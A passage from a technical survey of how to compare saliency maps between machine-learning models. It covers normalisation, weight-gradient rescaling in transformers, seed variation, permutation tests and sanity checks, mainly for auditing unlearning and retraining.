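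Min-max scaling has another flaw when there are few features. It turns both (2, 1) and (2, 1.99) into (1, 0), so a feature with half the importance of the other, or nearly the same importance, appears to have none. *Brain-Behavior Modeling from Multimodal MRI using Opportunistic Pretraining and Common-Cohort Adaptation* (2026) acknowledges this effect for models that combine two inputs, and warns that its normalised scores are not effect sizes that can be compared across models.

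An L1 share is easy to interpret as a feature's fraction of the total, and easy to adjust for area. *Feature salience* (2026), for instance, measures the share of attribution that falls on a watermark and corrects for the watermark's size. But a feature's share also depends on the gradients of the other features. If retraining changes the gradient from (2, 1) to (4, 1), the second feature's share falls from a third to a fifth, though the model responds to that feature as before. An auditor who saw only the shares might report that the model now relies less on it.

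#### What normalising hides

The greater drawback is that a normalised map cannot show that a model has become less responsive overall. The weights (2, 1) and (0.02, 0.01) give identical maps after any of these divisions, although setting the first feature to zero lowers the probability by 0.222 in the first model and 0.005 in the second. Someone interested only in decisions could argue that the maps should match, because the two models decide every case alike.

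That reply fails once the model has a bias term. Suppose the new logit is 0.02x₁ + 0.01x₂ + 2.97. At (1, 1) it equals 3, so the label and confidence match the original model's, and the normalised map is also the same. Yet if both features lie between 0 and 1, the logit stays between 2.97 and 3, and the model predicts the positive class for every input. In an unlearning test, a model whose output barely depends on a forgotten face could still produce a normalised map that highlights it.

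#### Alternatives to normalising each map

Dividing all of a model's maps by one constant, such as its average gradient norm on a fixed set of images, preserves differences in magnitude between images. Pfau and colleagues' standardisation within each model works on the same principle. For unlearning, the fixed set could come from the data the model is meant to retain. If gradients halve on forgotten images but stay the same on retained ones, the scaled maps will show the drop, whereas normalising each map separately would hide it.

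Rescaling by a constant exactly corrects for a change in logit scale, because multiplying the logits by c multiplies every logit gradient by c. No single constant can correct probability gradients in the same way. In the example, doubling the weights multiplies the probability gradient by 0.11 at the input (1, 1) but by 1.87 at (0.1, 0.1), where the model is less confident. Rescaling also removes any real change in sensitivity that affects all images equally, so researchers should report the constant used for each model.

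Ranks are unaffected by scale and resistant to outliers, but (2, 1.99) and (2, 0.01) have the same ranks, and tiny fluctuations can reorder the many pixels with scores near zero. Another option is to differentiate an output that does not depend on the scale of the logits. Croce and Hein propose one for their attacks, which is the correct class's logit minus the highest other logit, divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. Multiplying all the logits by a positive constant or adding the same amount to each changes neither the ratio nor its gradient. However, the ratio needs at least three classes, and features that affect only the third-highest logit will also appear in the map.

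Methods that satisfy completeness give the total a meaning, so there is less need to normalise it away. With a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients of the probability gives these scores:

| Logit | Scores at (1, 1) | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 2x₁ + x₂ | (0.302, 0.151) | 0.453 |
| 4x₁ + 2x₂ | (0.332, 0.166) | 0.498 |
| 0.02x₁ + 0.01x₂ | (0.0050, 0.0025) | 0.0075 |
| 0.02x₁ + 0.01x₂ + 2.97 | (0.0009, 0.0005) | 0.0014 |

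With Integrated Gradients of the probability, doubling the weights raises the scores by only 10%, and the two unresponsive models stand out. This works because the line to the baseline passes through inputs where the probability has not levelled off. Lerma and Lucas likewise expect methods that average along a line to work well with probabilities. Integrated Gradients scores for the logit would still double. The saturation results also show that the total can be sensible even when the pattern of scores is not.

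### Absolute values and fitted baselines

Taking absolute values hides sign reversals. Sundararajan and Taly (2018) show in *A Note about* that randomising a network's weights reversed the sign of the scores in parts of a handwritten 8. They add that rescaling each map for display "destroys the magnitude information", because it hides that the scores' total fell towards zero. Absolute values also break completeness. For example, the scores 0.5 and −0.4 sum to 0.1, but their absolute values sum to 0.9.

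When saliency scores are averaged over many inputs, the result can depend on whether absolute values are taken before or after averaging. If a feature scores 1 for half the inputs and −1 for the rest, averaging first gives 0, while taking absolute values first gives 1. An update that flipped the sign of some scores could therefore change the first result without changing how strongly any output depends on the feature. The brain-imaging study averages first and describes its result as net attribution, not as the average importance for individual participants.

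Integrated Gradients brings a further complication if each model has its own baseline. Choi, Duplessis and Belongie (2024), in *Unlearning-based Neural Interpretations*, argue that no fixed baseline suits every model and image. A black one, for example, makes it hard for dark pixels to score highly. Their method, UNI, takes one step of gradient ascent on the weights to raise the model's loss on the image. It then searches for a small change to the image that makes the original model's output match the altered model's output, and uses the changed image as the baseline. The line from baseline to image is supposed to run from no signal to full signal, so the model's confidence should rise steadily along it. For one network, the correlation between position on the line and confidence was 0.97 with UNI and 0.69 with ordinary Integrated Gradients.

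Using a separate baseline for each model may improve the explanation of each one, but the two models' maps can then differ because of their baselines, even if both models compute the same function near the image. A shared baseline may be neutral for only one of the models. A researcher could therefore compute four maps, using each model with each baseline. A difference between the models that appears with both baselines is unlikely to come from the choice of baseline alone.

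### Gradients with respect to the weights

Rescaling a model's weights can change the gradients with respect to those weights without changing the model's outputs or input gradients. Suppose a model computes f(x) = abx with the weights a = 2 and b = 3. Changing them to 4 and 1.5 leaves the output at 6x and the derivative with respect to x at 6. But the derivative with respect to a falls from 3x to 1.5x, and the derivative with respect to b rises from 2x to 4x.

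*Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim, 2026) shows that transformers allow the same rescaling. Each attention head computes a query vector and a key vector for every word, and the dot products between queries and keys determine how much each word draws on the others. Multiplying a head's query weights by c and dividing its key weights by c leaves every dot product, and therefore every output, unchanged. However, it divides the gradients for the query weights by c and multiplies those for the key weights by c.

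Developers use weight gradients to decide which heads to prune, assuming that a larger gradient means a more important head. Kim proves that, for heads with nonzero gradients that allow this rescaling, one can put the scores in any order by choosing the scales. If A and B are the squared gradient norms of a head's two sets of weights, rescaling by c changes its squared score from A + B to Ac² + B/c², which has no upper limit. Raising the scores one at a time can therefore produce any desired order without changing the model's predictions.

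In one test, Kim rescaled the heads of an ELECTRA language model that classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The original and the rescaled copy made identical predictions. Kim then ranked the heads by gradient in each model and removed the lowest-ranked 15% (22 heads). The two selections differed in only four heads, but accuracy fell to 50.92%, close to chance, with the original model's ranking and was 94.84% with the rescaled copy's.

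This was the largest gap in 14 such tests, and Kim chose the scales. The published models Kim examined were only slightly unbalanced, since multiplying by factors between 0.837 and 1.077 would equalise their paired weights. But mild rescaling still produced a gap of 17.89 percentage points on another task, and some compression tools routinely rescale weights this way.

Multiplying each gradient norm by the norm of the corresponding weights cancels the factor c, as does balancing the paired weights before measuring. A third remedy is to remove each head and measure the effect on the output. In 66 tests on single layers, each method selected the same top three heads before and after rescaling, whereas the rankings from raw gradients typically shared only one of the three. Kim notes that consistent rankings are not necessarily useful.

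Input gradients don't have this problem because they depend only on the function a model computes, a property Sundararajan and colleagues call implementation invariance. Multiplying all the logits by a constant changes that function, so it changes the gradients too. Grad-CAM is also unaffected by a compensated rescaling of its feature maps. If a feature map doubles and the next layer's weights halve to compensate, the derivative with respect to that map halves and the product of the two stays the same. UNI may be affected, because its baseline depends on a step along the weight gradient. Two models with identical outputs could therefore have different baselines and different maps.

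### Weight saliency in unlearning

SalUn, the unlearning method of Fan and colleagues, edits only the weights with the largest gradients. Rescaling could in principle change which weights it selects, though Kim did not test this. Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*, asked whether it matters at all which weights the method selects.

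They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, then removed one class at a time by training on random labels for that class and correct labels for the rest. They compared three versions of this removal, which differed only in the weights they updated: those SalUn selected, an equally large random selection, or every weight. They repeated this for ten classes per dataset with three seeds.

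All three versions stopped recognising the forgotten class. To test whether the network still represented the class internally, the researchers averaged the internal features of five forgotten images, then counted how many other images of that class had features closer to this average than to the averages for other classes. The table gives the percentages.

| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
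| SalUn's selection | 93.2% | 25.5% |
| Random selection | 93.9% | 26.7% |
| All weights | 93.6% | 27.4% |
| Retrained reference | 41.5% | 25.5% |
| Untrained network | 25.5% | 22.4% |

On CIFAR-10, the three versions were equivalent within a preset margin of five percentage points, and all were far from the reference. The CIFAR-100 results varied too much between classes to support the same conclusion. In a second test, which used a linear classifier trained on the internal features, the three versions were equivalent on both datasets.

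Habbati and colleagues attribute this to where the gradients are concentrated. The last two of the network's four blocks and its output layer accounted for about 92% of the squared size of the forget set's gradient on CIFAR-10 and 81% on CIFAR-100. Gradients on the retained data were similarly concentrated, at 95% and 79%, so the pattern is not specific to the forgotten class. SalUn's selections for different classes overlapped only slightly more than random selections would, and no more than they overlapped with a selection based on retained data. The method therefore does not seem to locate where a class is stored.

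The concentration of squared gradient in the late layers is less striking given that these layers also contain most of the weights. On CIFAR-10, the last block and the output layer had about 83% of the squared gradient and about 75% of the network's weights.

Another experiment weakens the explanation. The researchers froze the last block and the output layer and updated only the earlier layers. Measured by accuracy, the networks still forgot the class, recognising at most 4% of its images. On CIFAR-100, however, the internal-feature test recovered 59% of the forgotten images, compared with 25.5% for SalUn. Updating the late layers is therefore unnecessary for changing the label, but it changes how the features of the forgotten class are arranged. The study covers only the removal of whole classes from one type of network, so the choice of weights might matter more when the forget set is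 a random selection of images.

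## Whether a difference exceeds ordinary variation between trainings

Normalising can remove differences in gradient scale, but models trained by the same recipe can also differ in which features their maps highlight. Black and colleagues trained networks on the same credit data with different random seeds and found that, for a typical applicant, two networks' maps shared only 27% of their five highest-scoring features. If a bank retrained a credit-scoring network on new data and found the same overlap between the old and new maps, that would be no evidence that the new data had changed what the model relies on.

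A difference between two models can still be real even if chance caused it. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) describes policies (models that choose a series of actions) that had different saliency maps even though formal verification confirmed that they behaved identically on their task. The policies behaved differently once conditions changed. Someone who only wants to know whether a deployed model differs from its predecessor can compare the two directly. But showing that adding or removing data caused the difference requires a comparison with models that differ only by chance.

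### Retraining with a new seed

Black and colleagues measured this chance variation on seven datasets. Five are tables: German and Taiwanese credit records, census records (Adult), brain recordings (Seizure) and patients who took the drug warfarin. The other two contain images of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and colon tissue. In one condition, the models differed only in their random initial weights. In the other, each model's training set omitted a different example. The researchers trained 500 models per condition for each table and 200 for each image dataset.

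They then drew models at random from these pools and compared the plain gradient maps of each pair on the same test inputs, using 276 pairs for tabular data and 40 for images. As a baseline, they compared the maps of different inputs in a single model. The table gives the average similarities, with baselines from the seed condition. The last three columns use Spearman correlation for tabular data and structural similarity (SSIM) for the two image datasets.

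| Dataset | Top-5 overlap: baseline | New seed | One example left out | Spearman or SSIM: baseline | New seed | One example left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.59 |
| Adult | 0.46 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.09 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| Seizure | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| Warfarin | 0.37 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.15 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Taiwanese Credit | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
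| Fashion-MNIST | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.62 |
| Colon | 0.00 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.81 |

On Adult, the maps from two seeds share about four of their top five features. On German Credit they share little more than one of the five, though this is still above the 8% overlap expected from random maps of its 61 features. German Credit has only 1,000 records, and its models also differ in their predictions. At least two of 24 models made different predictions for 57% of test applicants, so some of the variation in the maps probably reflects real differences in the models' behaviour.

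That explanation fits Seizure less well, where the same kind of disagreement affected only 6% of test inputs and the top-5 overlap was even lower, at 0.12. Seizure's features are 178 successive readings from a brain recording. Neighbouring readings probably carry similar information, so the peak of a map could move by a few readings without much change in what the model detects.

The two measures conflict on Fashion-MNIST. SSIM is higher between maps of two different garments in one model (0.50) than between maps of one garment in two models (0.25), but top-5 overlap is lower (0.00 versus 0.26). One possible reason is that each network gives all its maps a characteristic texture, which affects SSIM but not the overlap of the five brightest pixels. The SSIM baseline is also uncertain. It was 0.78 in the condition that left out one example, although both baselines describe ordinary networks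 trained on nearly the same data. The other baselines differed by at most 0.06 between conditions.

Black and colleagues report that maps of the same input in two models are usually only two to three times as similar as maps of random inputs in one model. This ratio can mislead because a high baseline similarity between random inputs is not always a bad sign. The linear model 3x₁ + x₂ has the same gradient at every input, so its baseline would be 1, the maximum, and the ratio could not exceed 1 even if models trained from different seeds had identical maps. For a before-and-after comparison, the similarity between maps from different seeds is more useful than the ratio. If the old and new models' maps differ no more than maps from different seeds do, ordinary variation between trainings could explain the difference.

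### Leaving out a single example

The single-example results matter most for claims about data removal. Fashion-MNIST has 60,000 training images, and leaving one out can hardly change what a classifier should rely on. Yet two networks, each trained without a different image, shared only 57% of their top five pixels. Small differences early in training can grow as each update builds on the last.

Suppose an auditor retrains a Fashion-MNIST model without one customer's photograph and finds that the saliency map of that photograph has changed. This doesn't show that the photograph's influence was visible in the old map, because leaving out another photograph might have changed the map just as much. The auditor could check by retraining several times, leaving out a different random photograph each time, and measuring how much the map changes. For a larger forget set, the random sets should match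 it in size and mix of classes.

A difference beyond ordinary variation would be easier to detect in the Warfarin and Taiwanese Credit models, whose maps had Spearman correlations of about 0.95 when one example was left out. If removing a particular group of records lowered the correlation to 0.8, the drop would be clearly larger than the effect of removing an arbitrary record, but the auditor would still need to compare it with the effect of removing a random group of the same size.

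### Seeds in text models

Language models vary in a similar way. Madhyastha and Jain (2019), in *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed*, trained convolutional and recurrent text classifiers with ten random seeds each. On average, 40% to 60% of the most important words differed between seeds. Most of their analysis uses attention weights, which determine how much the network draws on each word, but gradient maps showed a similar pattern.

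They measured disagreement over the top 20% of words with the Jaccard distance, which is the share of words in either set that are not in both. If the 40% to 60% refers to this distance, the variation is large, but two seeds still shared 57% to 75% of their top words, compared with about 20% for random maps.

More recent work on pretrained transformers finds that stability depends heavily on the task. In *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026) fine-tuned 200 models per dataset from the same pretrained weights. The seed set the order of the examples, the initial weights of the output layer and which neurons dropout temporarily switched off. They produced the maps with layer-wise relevance propagation and compared only models with equivalent accuracy, on texts that all the models labelled the same way.

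In the simplest task, one class of sentences contained the name "John" and the other "James". The maps were almost identical across seeds and highlighted the name. The researchers then replaced "James" with a random word, so that only the absence of "John" marked the second class. Stability for that class fell to about 0.7, because it no longer had a particular word to highlight. Stability also differed greatly between two realistic tasks, sorting scientific abstracts by field and separating news from opinion. The researchers attribute this to the more distinctive vocabulary of the abstracts.

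The 0.7 is the average correlation between one model's map and the mean map of all the others. Averaging removes most of the noise from the mean map, so this figure is higher than the correlation between two individual models' maps. If each map is a shared pattern plus independent noise, a map's correlation with the mean of many others is roughly the square root of its correlation with a single other map, so 0.7 would correspond to about 0.5 for a pair.

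Because stability can differ this much between two classes of the same task, researchers can't use another study's estimate of seed variation. They need to measure it with their own model, task and inputs. This is harder for very large models, which few organisations can afford to train twice.

### Averaging over models

Averaging the maps of several models reduces the variation. Black and colleagues formed ensembles of 5 to 20 models and averaged their gradients for the class that most of the models predicted. This roughly doubled the agreement between maps on their main measures, and agreement kept rising as the ensembles grew.

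If each map is a shared pattern plus independent noise of equal size, and two single-model maps have a correlation of r, then two averages of n maps each have a correlation of

nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

For German Credit, r between single maps from different seeds was 0.28. The formula predicts an r of 0.66 for ensembles of five and 0.85 for ensembles of 15. Even when single maps agree poorly, averaging them can reveal a stable pattern if one exists.

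Black and colleagues also let their ensembles abstain when the vote between the two leading classes was too close. With ten or more models, no two ensembles gave conflicting answers on any test input. For German Credit, where abstentions were common, leaving out the inputs on which ensembles abstained also made the maps agree more. Ensembles of five always abstained, because even a unanimous vote would occur by chance with probability 2/32, or 6%, above the 5% limit of their test.

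An averaged map describes the ensemble and may not match any individual model. If half the models rely on one feature and half on another, the average highlights both. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends accompanying any averaged map with the spread of scores across models, or with how often each feature reaches the top of the ranking.

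Madhyastha and Jain instead average the weights within a single training run, updating a running average after every batch and resetting the model to it at the end of each epoch. This made both attention and gradient maps more consistent across seeds and cut the variation in accuracy by 72% on average. But the averaging has to happen during training, so it can't help an auditor who receives a finished model.

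### Averaging over regions and images

Maps can also become more stable if researchers compare them at a coarser level. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) proposes OSCAR, which ranks image regions over a whole dataset. It divides every image into the same blocks, averages the attribution in each block, ranks the blocks within each image, and takes each block's median rank over all the test images.

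One experiment used three networks. The first learned to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, from a training set in which 99.5% of the blond people were women and 99.5% of the others were men. The second learned to recognise gender, and the third learned hair colour from more balanced data. OSCAR measures how closely the first network's ranking follows the second's, after accounting for what both share with the third. With Grad-CAM maps, this partial correlation was 0.96 for one architecture and 0.85 for another.

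Achara and colleagues report that these correlations were highly stable when they retrained all three networks with new seeds. But the partial correlation fell from strongly positive to negative as the share of blond men and non-blond women in the training data rose to 40%. A before-and-after measure needs both this stability across seeds and this sensitivity to the data, and the results contradict the view that seed variation makes all such comparisons useless.

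The researchers attribute the stability to averaging within blocks, which smooths pixel noise, and to ranking, which removes differences in scale. Taking the median over 1,000 test images should also help, though it can't remove a quirk that a network shows on every image. The method also requires roughly aligned images, so that a given block covers the same feature, such as the mouth, in all of them.

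This stability is limited evidence. The networks started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, so changing the seed left most of the starting weights the same. The stable quantity is a correlation between three networks' rankings, which could stay the same even if the rankings shifted. Stability also varied with the method and the architecture. Grad-CAM gave more stable results than relevance propagation for one of the other architectures tested and less stable ones for another.

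OSCAR's significance test shuffles the regions to see whether two rankings match better than they would by chance. A separate calculation resamples the test images to estimate uncertainty. Neither includes variation between trainings with different seeds, so a small p-value from OSCAR does not mean that a difference between an old and a new model exceeds that variation.

### Comparing groups of models

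A sound test trains several models with the old recipe and several with the new one, using different seeds throughout. For each pair of models, the researcher computes the similarity between their maps and averages it over a fixed set of test inputs. The result is

T = average similarity within groups − average similarity between groups

Suppose the average similarity is 0.70 between maps from the same recipe and 0.55 between maps from different recipes. T, the first average minus the second, is 0.15, so changing the recipe has an effect beyond that of changing the seed. If both averages are 0.55, T is zero, and the difference between an old map and a new one is ordinary retraining variation.

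The researcher should also report the averages for the old and new groups separately. If old models agree at 0.80 and new ones at 0.50, the new recipe may produce less consistent maps without favouring different features on average.

An auditor who has named a suspicious feature in advance can score each model with a single number, such as the share of attribution on ink marks, and compare the two groups' averages. This is simpler and avoids searching thousands of pixels for the ones that happen to differ most.

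### The permutation test

A permutation test estimates how often chance alone would produce a T as large as the one observed. Take five old and five new models. If the change in recipe had no effect, the labels "old" and "new" would be arbitrary, and any five of the ten models could equally well have been the old ones. The number of ways to choose them is

10! / (5! × 5!) = 252

The researcher computes T for all 252 choices. The p-value is the fraction of choices that give a T at least as large as the actual grouping does. Swapping the names of the two groups leaves T unchanged, so at least two choices always meet this condition, and the smallest possible p-value is 2/252, or about 0.008.

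| Models per side | Possible groupings | Smallest p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 2/20 = 0.10 |
| 4 | 70 | 2/70 = 0.029 |
| 5 | 252 | 2/252 = 0.008 |
| 6 | 924 | 2/924 = 0.002 |

With three models per side, the two-sided test cannot reach the usual 0.05 threshold, however large the difference. If the auditor predicted before looking that the share of attribution on ink would fall, the same grouping with the two sides swapped no longer counts as equally extreme, and the smallest possible p-value is 1/20, or exactly 0.05.

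More test images do not make up for too few models. Ten models form 45 pairs, so a thousand images would give 45,000 similarity scores, but these scores still come from only ten training runs. A test that treated the scores as independent could give a tiny p-value for a difference caused by one unusual seed.

An auditor often has just one updated model but can compare it with n models trained by the old recipe, for example by testing whether it is the least similar to the rest. Any of the n + 1 models could be the least similar by chance, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1). Reaching a p-value of 0.05 requires at least 19 old-recipe models.

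### Models that share starting weights

Several results suggest that sharing starting weights makes a fine-tuned or unlearned model's maps more like the original's. In the experiments by Black and colleagues, on six of the seven datasets, maps were more similar when an example was left out and the initial weights were kept than when the seed was changed. On the seventh, Colon, the two conditions gave almost the same result. The Colon networks all started from a pretrained model, so a new seed could change only the weights added to that model.

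Apicella and colleagues separated the sources of randomness more fully by training groups of 100 networks that differed only in their initial weights, the order of the training examples or the neurons that dropout switched off. They compared gradient maps only where two networks predicted the same class. Agreement was generally lowest when the initial weights varied, although the gap was small for images. *What makes vertical federated learning work with thirteen samples?* (2026), a study of heat stress in coral, is an extreme case because it had only 13 samples. The features with the highest gradient scores overlapped no more across seeds than random choices would (a stability index of 0.00 to 0.06). When the initial weights stayed the same and the training samples changed, the index was 0.13 to 0.30.

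Variation between models trained from scratch is too lenient a standard for judging a fine-tuned model. Suppose the maps of two models trained from scratch have a similarity of 0.30, those of the original and a fine-tuned copy have a similarity of 0.70, and further training on the old data would have left the similarity at 0.95. The new data had a substantial effect, even though the copy seems to have changed very little when compared with the models trained from scratch.

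The control for fine-tuning should start from the same original weights and train for the same number of steps with the same settings, but on the old data. For unlearning, the control can apply the same method to a random forget set of the same size and class mix. This separates the effect of forgetting particular examples from the disturbance the method causes regardless of which examples are in the forget set. The researcher can run the actual change and its control with five seeds each and use the same permutation test.

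A result from one original model may not hold for another. To draw a more general conclusion, the researcher can start from several originals and make one updated copy and one control copy of each. The researcher then swaps the "updated" and "control" labels only within each pair. Five originals allow 2⁵ = 32 combinations of labels. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 1/32, or about 0.03, for a one-sided test of whether updated copies move further from their originals than control copies do.

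Comparing an unlearned model with a retrained reference raises another problem, because the reference usually starts from fresh weights, as it did in the people-counting study. A fairer design would train five originals with different seeds, apply unlearning to each, and train five references with five more seeds. No two of the ten final models would then share starting weights, and the permutation test could compare the two groups. To claim that unlearning matched retraining, the researcher would have to set the largest acceptable difference beforehand and show that the actual difference is smaller. A large p-value would not be enough, since ten models may be too few to detect a modest difference.

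## Whether saliency maps respond to the model at all

Comparing groups of models can reveal a change only if it affects their saliency maps. If a saliency method produces nearly the same map for every model, the old and new maps will agree whatever the update did. Adebayo and colleagues designed their sanity checks to catch such methods by comparing the maps of two models that certainly differ, such as a trained network and a copy with random weights.

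### Randomising the weights

The tests used Inception v3, a large image classifier trained on ImageNet, and two kinds of small network trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and on Fashion-MNIST. In cascading randomisation, Adebayo and colleagues gave the output layer random weights, computed new maps, then did the same to the layer below, and so on until no trained weights remained. This took 17 steps for Inception v3. They also randomised each layer separately, leaving the others as trained.

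They compared the maps with the originals using Spearman correlation, SSIM and the correlation between histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), which summarise the directions of edges in each part of a map.

| Method | Maps after cascading randomisation |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient, Grad-CAM | Changed |
| Integrated Gradients, gradient times input | Signed rank correlation soon fell to zero, but the object stayed visible |
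| Guided Backprop, Guided Grad-CAM | Hardly changed, even with every weight random |

Guided Backprop changes the gradient calculation by setting negative values to zero at every ReLU during the backward pass. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the Guided Backprop map by the Grad-CAM map.

Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result because it multiplies an average gradient by the difference between the input and the baseline. Suppose a fifth of an image's pixels are 1 and the rest are 0, and we multiply the image by two unrelated sets of random numbers that are equally likely to be positive or negative. The two products have an expected Spearman correlation of zero if we keep the signs, but about 0.98 if we take absolute values (with tied pixels sharing a rank), because both products are zero on the same four-fifths of the image.

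Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, removed this multiplier. The Inception maps then looked random from the third randomised layer onwards, and their SSIM with the original was about half what it had been with the multiplier. In a language model that classified sentences by sentiment, the maps changed under randomisation with or without the multiplier. A word's score is a sum over the dimensions of its embedding, so positive and negative terms can cancel. Kokhlikyan and colleagues recommend computing maps both ways. If two maps for an image model agree only with the multiplier, they may agree because both were multiplied by the same image.

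### Training on random labels

In a second check, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and trained networks to memorise them. These networks matched the shuffled labels on over 95% of the training images but did no better than chance on test images. Their plain gradient and SmoothGrad maps differed substantially from those of normally trained networks, and their Grad-CAM maps became more disconnected. Guided Backprop still gave positive scores to most of the digit. In the Integrated Gradients maps, many scores changed sign but the digit's shape remained, so an analyst could mistake the map for a legitimate explanation.

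This check resembles ordinary retraining more closely because both networks are trained. Black and colleagues found that plain gradient maps from two Fashion-MNIST networks can differ greatly when only the seed changes, so the check needs a control for retraining variation.

### Why some methods behave like edge detectors

An edge detector highlights sharp transitions in an image without using any model. Adebayo and colleagues show how a gradient map can do much the same, using a network that slides one 3 × 3 filter w over the image, applies ReLU and adds up the results. The gradient at pixel (i, j) is

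∂f/∂x(i, j) = Σₖₗ a(i + k, j + l) × w(k, l)

where k and l run from −1 to 1, and a is 1 where the filter's output is positive and 0 elsewhere. In a uniform region, a is the same everywhere, so every pixel has the same gradient. Near an edge, a varies and so does the gradient. The edge therefore shows up even if the filter is random.

*When Explanations Lie* (2019) traces the problem in deep networks to the matrices that carry scores back through the layers. Many modified backpropagation rules favour positive values, and a product of many non-negative matrices tends towards rank one, where every starting vector becomes a multiple of the same pattern. For example, applying the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) four times turns (1, 0) into (41, 40) and (0, 1) into (40, 41). In the same way, different signals from the top of the network end up as almost identical maps.

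DeepLIFT was the only modified rule tested that avoided this convergence, and the plain gradient does not converge either. A newer method, SplitLRP, has a similar weakness. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised the last three feed-forward layers of VGG-16 and found that SplitLRP's maps were almost unchanged (HOG similarity 0.99, Spearman correlation 1.00).

Such methods are a poor choice for checking an update that retrains only the later layers, because the maps could stay the same even if the update completely changed which class each feature supports.

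### The verdict depends on the task

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that an unchanged map is sometimes correct. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a trained network and a random one may both respond mainly to the digit. In that case, similar maps are weak evidence about the saliency method.

They express the objection in causal terms. The task determines both what the trained model learns and which images the researcher tests, so it can confound the effect of the model on the map. Their remedy is to average over several tasks t:

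effect(x) = Σₜ [S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)] × P(t | x)

Here S(x; M) is the saliency map of image x for model M, Mₜ is a model trained on task t, M′ is a random model, and P(t | x) is the probability of task t given image x. The original check is the special case that uses only natural tasks.

They then built tasks for which training should change what a network responds to. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to tell whole digits from halves. For whole digits, its Guided Backprop maps clearly differed from a random network's. In another, they added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit. They trained one network to identify the digit and another to identify the addition, and each reached 99% accuracy. Both Guided Backprop and the plain gradient highlighted the object that each network needed for its task.

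A third task used pairs of photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, in which only one picture determined the label. After a network was fine-tuned on these pairs, its maps highlighted the relevant picture more than the other, while the maps of the pretrained network and a random network highlighted both.

These results show that Guided Backprop can respond to training, but the evidence consists of example maps from tasks designed to make the difference large. They do not show that the method is safe for checking an ordinary update. If the main object in each picture stays the same and the model changes only in how it uses the details, the conditions are closer to those in which Guided Backprop failed.

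### What random weights leave intact

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, begin with two tests that rank saliency methods differently. When they blurred the patches each method ranked highest and measured how far the model's output fell, Guided Backprop and several forms of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) clearly beat the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients, although they do worse on cascading randomisation.

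This is partly because randomising from the top leaves the trained lower layers unchanged. If their output doesn't depend on a patch of grass, the output of the layers above can't depend on it either, whatever their weights. A correct map should therefore give the grass a low score before and after randomisation.

Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Suppose every activation in a large-valued group is at least K times every activation in a small-valued group, and the next layer's weights are random with mean zero. When the large group's total contribution is positive, the probability that the small group's contribution exceeds it is at most

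½ − arctan(K/γ)/π

where γ is the square root of the number of small activations divided by the number of large ones. With groups of equal size and K = 10, this is about 3%. The regions with the strongest activations will therefore usually dominate a map even when the layers above are random.

Skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged, preserve still more. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of ResNet-34, its logits remained strongly correlated with the originals, and the LRP maps barely changed. A very different map would have exaggerated the change in the model. Researchers should therefore measure how much the output changed before treating a stable map as a failure.

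This defence has limits when the output changes. In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) found that randomising only the top layer of VGG-16 or ResNet-18 reduced ImageNet accuracy to chance. A map that stays the same may correctly show which features still influence the output, but it cannot show that the model can no longer classify the object correctly.

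### Scores that reward noise

The similarity scores are a second part of the explanation. Like SSIM, Spearman correlation can make a noisy method look sensitive to the model. Binder and colleagues prove that, if the covariance between two maps is not negative, their expected Spearman correlation is lowest when the maps are unrelated. *Playing the network backward* (2026) cites their work as a reason to omit SSIM but still uses Spearman correlation.

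To compare methods on a common scale, Binder and colleagues divide each map by the square root of its second moment, which is the average squared score:

normalised A = A / √(average of A²)

They prefer this to the standard deviation, which measures distance from the map's mean, because a score of zero means "no contribution" in these methods.

The mean squared difference between two normalised maps is 0 if they have the same pattern, 2 if they are unrelated and each averages zero, and 4 if one is the other with its signs reversed. It is 0 for the earlier maps (3, 1) and (6, 2), and 0.8 for (3, 1) and (1, 3). In their experiments, the gradient methods gave values close to 2, as noise would.

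Noise still lowers the measured similarity, so Binder and colleagues conclude that the test can show whether randomisation affects a method's maps, but not which of two methods that pass it is better.

### Repairs to the test

One of the three changes Hedström and colleagues tried was randomising from the bottom up, which destroys the learned features first. SSIM then fell faster for all methods, including Guided Backprop, which had seemed almost unaffected when randomisation began at the top.

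Their Smooth test averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the input before comparing. This raised SSIM most for the gradient methods, as expected if noise had helped them by lowering it. But the largest gap between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 for VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 for ResNet-18. The noise that averaging removes therefore explains only about a tenth of the gap.

Their Efficient test does without similarity scores. It sorts a map's scores into 100 bins, computes the entropy ξ of the resulting histogram, and measures the relative increase after full randomisation:

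score = (ξ(random) − ξ(original)) / ξ(original)

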